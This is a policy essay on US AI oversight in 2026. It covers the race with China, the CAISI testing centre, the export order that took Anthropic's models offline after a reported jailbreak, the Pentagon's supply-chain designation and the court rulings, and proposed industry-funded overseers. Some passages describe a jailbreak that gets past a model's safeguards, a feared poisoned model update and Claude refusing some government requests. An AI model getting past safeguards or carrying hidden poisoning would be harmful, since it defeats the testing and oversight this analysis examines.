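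Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2025. The White House says that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and data from distillation to train Kimi K3. McGuire adds that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs specialised chips, almost all of them made by American companies. He thinks China stays within six to eight months of the United States only by relying more on American technology.

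This is a good answer to the claim that a lead cannot last, but it also weakens the case against an overseer. If stricter export controls can keep China eight months behind, the United States can more easily spend two months on testing than if the gap is three months. Someone who accepts Feith's whole argument could support both the controls and the tests.

Sacks replies instead that there is "very little evidence" for the catastrophe that regulators want to prevent. He called Anthropic's Mythos model comparable to a cyber weapon and said he was open to evidence of real problems, but he thought Washington was close to a "moral panic". He is right that an overseer should have to show why a particular model is dangerous, but it can only do that with access to the model and enough time to test it.

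### Strategic dominance

*Strategic dominance* is a term coined here, by analogy with fiscal dominance, for a situation in which an overseer keeps its powers but the government's need to stay ahead of a rival determines how the overseer uses them. In game theory, the phrase instead means that one strategy does at least as well as another whatever the other players do.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that an overseer holds a model for *h* months, that the government believes each month costs the country *v*, and that overriding the overseer would cost the government *k*. (The opening section's model called the cost of override *c* and used *k* for something else.) The government overrides when *vh* is greater than *k*, so the longest hold that survives is

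*h* = *k*/*v*

With *k* at 6 and *v* at 1, the overseer can hold a model for six months. If alarming news from China raises *v* to 3, the limit falls to two months. A legislature could respond by making an override harder, for example by requiring a public vote. If that doubled *k* to 12, the limit would rise to four months, and returning to six would require a *k* of 18. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

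Suppose an overseer needs four months to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If *k* is 6 and *v* is 3, it can expect an override after two months. It could insist on four months and be overridden, or it could run only the quickest tests and finish in two. An overseer that also wants its budget renewed and its members reappointed has good reason to run the quickest tests. If it isn't sure how alarmed the government is, it may stop after six weeks to avoid an override.

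The official record would then show a review that ended on time, with no order from the president and no dismissal. The Federal Reserve made a similar calculation in 1947, when it expected that challenging the Treasury would lead Congress to take away its powers. Later investigators would have to look for tests that the overseer planned but never ran, which would be easier to find if the overseer had to publish its test plan in advance.

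In the model, every month of delay is equally harmful. But a government that mainly fears being overtaken may tolerate the first few months and object strongly only when the rival is about to overtake it. The longest safe hold would then depend directly on the size of the lead, so an overseer could safely impose a much longer hold with an eight-month lead than with a three-month one.

### When the cost of delay is a belief

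The comparison with fiscal dominance breaks down because Sargent and Wallace's argument rests on the accounting of a government deficit. No similar accounting determines *v*, which is an official's belief about how much harm a month's delay would do. That belief can be wrong or the result of lobbying.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 shows how quickly beliefs about America's lead can change. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, until recently Anthropic's flagship model, in one public ranking. Officials had previously taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

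A week after the release, British and American government testers published less alarming results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 did complete the attack once in ten attempts, so the alarm had some basis. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. An overseer defending a hold during that first week would have had to answer the headline without these results.

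Companies on both sides also have reasons to make the race look close. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. American developers can cite claims like Z.ai's when they ask for lighter rules, and the government relies on those developers for much of its information about AI. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that describing the contest as democracy against autocracy obscures how much private companies shape it. The companies' warnings may still be true, but their interest in the outcome is a good reason to want independent measurements.

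The government's conduct suggests that *v* depends on who is asking for the delay. Feith complains that the Trump administration approved sales of two Nvidia chips to China in 2025, the H20 in July and the more powerful H200 in December. China had received no H200s by April 2026, perhaps because Beijing resisted the purchases. Even so, a government that thought every month was vital would probably not offer its rival better chips. Officials may have believed the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but that argument also treats a few months' lead as something the country can trade for other goals.

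### A formal model of the race

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race supports Sacks's worry more strongly than his own argument did. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. More safety makes a team slower, and the first to finish wins everything.

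Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Let *e* measure their enmity. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore discourage the follower from making that cut only by keeping *s* at or below Δ/*e*.

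With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. If enmity rises to 1, that level falls to 0.2. The original model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's government requires a safety level of 0.5. The follower can now overtake by choosing a level just under 0.3, so the rule lets the rival win and makes a disaster more likely than if the leader had stayed at 0.4.

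That result depends on the race having a single finish line. So far, several companies have released AI models of similar ability within months of each other, and none has won everything. In the race model, all safety work also slows the leader down, but in practice a developer can keep training while an overseer tests a finished AI model. If one country got close to an AI that could give it lasting control over its rivals, the race model would become more relevant, and an overseer would find it much harder to insist on a delay.

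Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more information can make the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut safety. In the override model, publishing an accurate measurement of the lead can protect an overseer by correcting officials' exaggerated estimate of *v*, as the July tests of Kimi K3 might have done. But if the rival really is only a few weeks behind, publication could give the government a reason to override.

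## The United States AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

A small office in the US Commerce Department produced some of the July 2026 test results that showed Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. The office began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models for the federal government, which makes it the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI overseer. In 2026 it lost two directors and, according to press reports, much of its freedom to publish.

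### An office without a statute

President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of an executive order on AI safety. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, a wiki page, records that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to their models. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

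President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

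Congress voted on neither the centre's founding nor its renaming, because no statute defines the centre's job. The centre cannot demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault, and its director has no protection from removal. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to take account of the centre's findings.

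Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, and a federal loan raised its funding to about $15 million in 2026. Its staff is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

### April and May 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director, but he lasted only four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year.

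The Commerce Department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still completing his paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. On either account, the government was choosing who would run the tests rather than punishing Burns for a finding, because he had no time to produce one.

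On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website, though the testing continued. Unnamed sources told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign.

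### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to set up a voluntary scheme:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
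3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Their early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure from attack.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. It also gives CAISI very little to do. The officials designing the scheme had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either of them about a particular model.

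Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows a lot about hacking and can work with classified intelligence, whereas CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. But the order's tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for its ability to help a novice make a pathogen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. Those centres depend on the defence department, though, and in the early 1970s the nuclear laboratories were slow to voice doubts about reactor safety while they relied on the Atomic Energy Commission for contracts.

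### Which reports stopped

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. This happened amid fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group.

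Secrecy can be justified here, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But that risk does not explain why CAISI later published findings about hacking. They appeared in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and in the Kimi K3 results, which it published with the British institute six days later. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, guidance on responding to incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 2027.

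The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". It is harder to say exactly what has stopped, but the obvious gap is in reports devoted to American models. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 included American models mainly for comparison and gave several of their results only as group averages. NIST's list appears to contain no full evaluation of a named American model since the joint tests with Britain, which took place under the institute's original name, so the pause may have confirmed an existing practice. This practice suits the government because a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses supports its policy, while a report on an American model's dangers would lead people to ask why officials had allowed its release.

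Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In the letter, which his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

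In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent Lutnick questions about the lost directors, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to study this and publish its findings where appropriate.

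### A resignation and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months into the job. Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House ousted Fall as well as Burns, but there is little public evidence for that. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and still held the post in November.

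The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. The order had classified the tests but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the administration did not have to "broadcast" everything that was not secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies that met officials on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

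Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Unnamed sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A developer that publishes a model's weights would therefore be unable to volunteer that model for review under the framework.

### The White House connection

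On 29 September Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and CAISI became CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It does not name the office, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

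Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. They have a point about influence, because distance from the White House had not helped the centre. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's latest models days before the government's export restrictions took the model offline in June, but Transformer found that the president's advisers and business leaders decided the matter with little regard for those tests.

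There is less evidence of additional funding. The think tank IFP lists several ways the executive branch could fund the centre without waiting for Congress, such as moving existing NIST funds or drawing on a Commerce Department reserve. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million.

Influence that depends on access to particular people can also disappear when they leave. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, coordinated AI policy for eight months and then left. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the search for a replacement arrangement. Unlike an informal request, a published order could have set out what the White House may ask of the centre, giving Congress a text to review and staff a rule to cite if someone asked them to change a finding.

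### Overridden or simply directed?

The table matches the events of 2026 to the routes of override.

| Event | Closest route | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | Dismissal | The department confirmed choosing someone else, but the Anthropic motive comes from press reports |
| Deleted announcement, May | Secrecy | The deletion is public, but the White House's role rests on unnamed sources |
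| Executive Order 14409, June | Bypass | Published order |
| Pause in public reports, June | Instruction and secrecy | Unnamed sources |
| Fall's resignation, July | None shown | Confirmed by the department, without a reason |
| Withheld framework, August | Secrecy | Confirmed by a White House official |
| Small budget and no permanent director | Starvation | Public record |
| Informal reporting to the White House, by November | Instruction | Two anonymous former officials |

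Several of these matches are loose. The order bypassed CAISI's expertise but did not reduce its legal powers, because CAISI had never been able to designate or restrict a model. The small budget predates the events of 2026, and at least some of the delay in finding a director may be ordinary slowness. Emma Hatheway, a technology policy student at Columbia University, had argued in May that the centre was never independent, citing its voluntary agreements and its description of itself as industry's point of contact (*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026).

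So in most of these cases the government directed one of its own offices, which it was legally entitled to do. The pause in reports is the best candidate for an override, because CAISI had been deciding what to tell the public and officials stopped it. Even then, officials only had to give an instruction, whereas Trump had to dismiss three members of the PCLOB and defend the dismissals in court to silence it.

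In the opening section's model, an overseer can hold out for more testing than the government wants only if the government would lose something by overriding it. The government would lose almost nothing by overriding CAISI. Angry letters from Congress increase that loss a little, but neither Budd nor Khanna could make the administration publish anything.

### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either. It is part of a government department, and no statute guarantees its independence. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's because it leaves out CAISI's loan. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on the institute.

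The British institute also has a clearer public record of its work on American models. The safety documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported faults that the companies did not mention, but the difference suggests that the British institute's extra staff and money helped.

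The British institute still publishes despite its close ties to political leaders. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director had come from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. This supports the argument that an AI testing body can gain influence from such ties without giving up publication.

But it is easier for Britain to be open about these models. Apart from London-based Google DeepMind, the leading Western developers are American, so a British report on a dangerous model seldom embarrasses a British company. If a British company led the field and ministers believed it was racing China, they could tell the institute to stop publishing without a change in the law.

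## Security powers used directly on AI models in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain. In June the US Commerce Department took an Anthropic model off the market with a letter to the company. The department's own AI testing centre does not have the power to do this. No independent overseer took part in either decision.

### The letter of 12 June

The government's action was reportedly triggered by a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon security researchers found one for Anthropic's newest models, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government acted about a day later.

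Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which was open to the public. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

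Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter. Export rules usually list the goods that need a licence and apply to every exporter. With an is-informed letter, the department tells a single company that it needs a licence for something that would not otherwise require one, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. He did not explain what the models had done to raise that concern.

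The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. An online service does not normally know its users' nationality, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic disputed the danger the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found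 a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. This is a company's account of its own product, and Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claim.

The department later allowed specific trusted partners access to the models. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became publicly available again that day. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

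### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act can stop a company from sending a model's weights abroad, but Fable 5's users never receive the weights. They send questions to a server running the model and get back only its answers. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis for the point that if the server is in the United States, the software never leaves the country.

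The government also treats showing certain technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Officials wrote that rule with blueprints and source code in mind, but someone chatting with Fable 5 sees neither the model's code nor its weights. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power online fell outside the export rules.

The government may have a better argument under a different part of the Act, which lets it control Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services, whether or not any goods cross a border. Selling Chinese intelligence officers access to a hacking tool could count as support. But that would justify cutting off particular users, and it would be much harder to justify cutting off every foreign national on the same grounds. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared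 to be a "significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority" the government could claim. The company had few other arguments, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer an order for a judge to suspend. No court appears to have decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so the department could send a similar letter to another developer.

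### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had reasons to act quickly. If a jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service the abilities of a top hacking model, each day of access could let it into more networks. A hearing with evidence from both sides would take weeks. The department could withdraw its order, as it did after eighteen days, but the theft of data could not be undone. Publishing the jailbreak would also have shown every reader how to use it.

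This is a good argument for keeping the details from the public, but not from Anthropic, which already had the models and was best placed to fix them. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and officials described the problem only verbally, so the company had to work out which report had caused the order.

The export order was also poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese officer, but the order restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the criminal would have kept access. Because it could not, Americans who used the models to defend their networks lost access too.

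Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in a process with more steps. Rasser, who proposes a review agency of his own, reaches a similar view without accepting Anthropic's technical claims. He argues that even a sound case against the model needed a proper procedure, because without one, officials had taken one technology company's word over another's.

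### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The earlier dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military was allowed to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack a target without a person deciding.

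In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force it to comply.

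Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned Claude the next day. Anthropic also sued the Federal Reserve, one of the few defendants that showed no sign of having taken part, though it may not have been using Claude.

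Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. Paul Tucker worries about officials who make large choices about values without facing voters, and his concern applies even more strongly to Anthropic, since no legislature gave the company that job. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates real uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company he had many to choose from. The Pentagon could have just ended the contract, but it added penalties, and the lawsuits were about those penalties.

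### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Both laws required him to find in writing that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
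| Supplier's right to reply | None in the statute | Before the decision, or afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused § 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Michael was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, and the department's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary.

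Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no articulable basis for that fear and pointed to the government's own behaviour. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model.

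The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals saw the dispute differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. They reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had more than once refused government users. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

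The two rulings can both stand. The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling struck down the wider measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. Anthropic had estimated that all the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

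### How far the judges deferred

Some of the difference between the rulings comes from the law. It is easier to show that "any person" might manipulate a system than that "an adversary" might subvert it. Lin was also judging much broader measures. But the judges disagreed about some of the same facts too:

- *Refused requests.* In 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the federal disease-control agency. Lin treated this as a technical problem that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix. The appeals court counted such refusals as evidence of risk.
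- *A military operation.* According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a Pentagon supplier. Lin noted that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The appeals court thought the dispute left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.
- *Fair process.* Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to reply before the designation, because nothing made it urgent. The appeals court was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest it afterwards.

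Both courts accepted that they owed the government deference on national security. Lin deferred less once she saw signs that the security reason was a pretext. Two weeks earlier, *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) had urged courts to make that distinction. The appeals court asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its view and left the president and Hegseth to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

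The appeals court had leaned this way since April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", a comparison that makes almost any company's loss look small.

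The majority had a reasonable point about trained behaviour, because a buyer can test a model extensively and still not know how it will respond to every order in combat. But this is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. If trained-in refusals and a dispute over terms are enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate almost any developer that argues with it.

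On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November.

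### Security fears can also stop a model

In June 2026 the US government cited security as its reason for an order that took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide, although people who make the China race argument usually treat security as a reason to release models faster. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order on testing had ruled out a compulsory licence.

The opening section's model of override allows for this. The government's loss, *k*(*d* − *g*)², is the same whether an overseer tests for a given number of days less than the government wants or the same number more. Suppose an alarmed government wants 40 days of testing, with *c* at 400 and *k* at 4. The overseer cannot clear the model before day 30 without provoking an override. Depending on what had frightened officials, the same overseer could face demands to hurry in May and to stop in June.

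Halting a model does not necessarily improve safety. The June order reportedly began with one company's warning about another's product, passed to the government in a call to a cabinet secretary. If officials act on such warnings without testing them, a developer could get a rival's model withdrawn by exaggerating a flaw, and a real danger could go unnoticed because nobody powerful had reported it.

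### Going round a strong overseer

Suppose Congress had created an AI overseer before June 2026, with a secure budget, access to every model and the power to approve or refuse each release, and that the overseer had tested Fable 5 for a month and cleared it. Lutnick's letter could still have taken the model offline, because the letter relied on export-control law rather than the overseer's statute. The overseer would have kept all its powers, but its approval would have had no effect for eighteen days.

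If the overseer refused to clear a model for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could also use general powers such as the Defense Production Act to try to obtain it, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether that law can force a developer to remove its restrictions. The Pentagon could also designate a developer a supply-chain risk for following the overseer's advice and keeping a restriction. That might make other companies less willing to tell the overseer about their models' limits.

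Congress could specify in an AI statute that no other law may be used to release or withdraw a model, or that officials must first obtain the overseer's published opinion. In 1978, Congress similarly made FISA's procedures the only way to wiretap for intelligence inside the country, but President Bush's lawyers still claimed that a later vote in Congress overrode them. A president could make a similar argument about an AI statute, and judges who deferred as much as the September majority might accept it.

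## Proposed AI overseers and their weak points

In the weeks after the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market, executives, officials and lawyers proposed several permanent overseers for American AI. None existed by early December 2026. Most of the designs would let the president dismiss either the overseer's leaders or the people who supervise them. Few include a way to stop officials from using export controls to bypass the overseer.

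### A private regulator with a public supervisor

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published a plan for an AI overseer modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. AI companies would fund the new body, and a board of independent technical experts would review their models. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

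Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out that week, AI shares fell and officials sped up their work on rules that would give American companies more certainty. But David Sacks, who still advised President Trump, said K3 showed that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

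*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Its main advantage is that the president could not dismiss the board, which would belong to a private non-profit organisation. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, all members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a member. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private body for independence and accepts that its federal supervisor will follow the party in power.

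Private status may protect the board less than Thomas hopes. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as government officers, although Congress had set it up as a private non-profit corporation. The SEC appointed that board, whereas Thomas's would mostly choose its own members. But Thomas suggests that the statute either name the first members or create a selection committee that includes politicians and the supervisor. Either method could help a challenger argue that the board is part of the government.

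The supervisor would also have a lot of power. American courts do not let a private body's rules bind anyone without government approval, so the supervisor would have to approve every rule. Thomas would also let it request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the board's answer was inadequate. A president who wanted faster releases could therefore have the supervisor demand a weaker test. To guard against this, Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor may intervene, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts review disputes. Override clauses mostly serve to make overrides slower and more visible, and these limits would do that.

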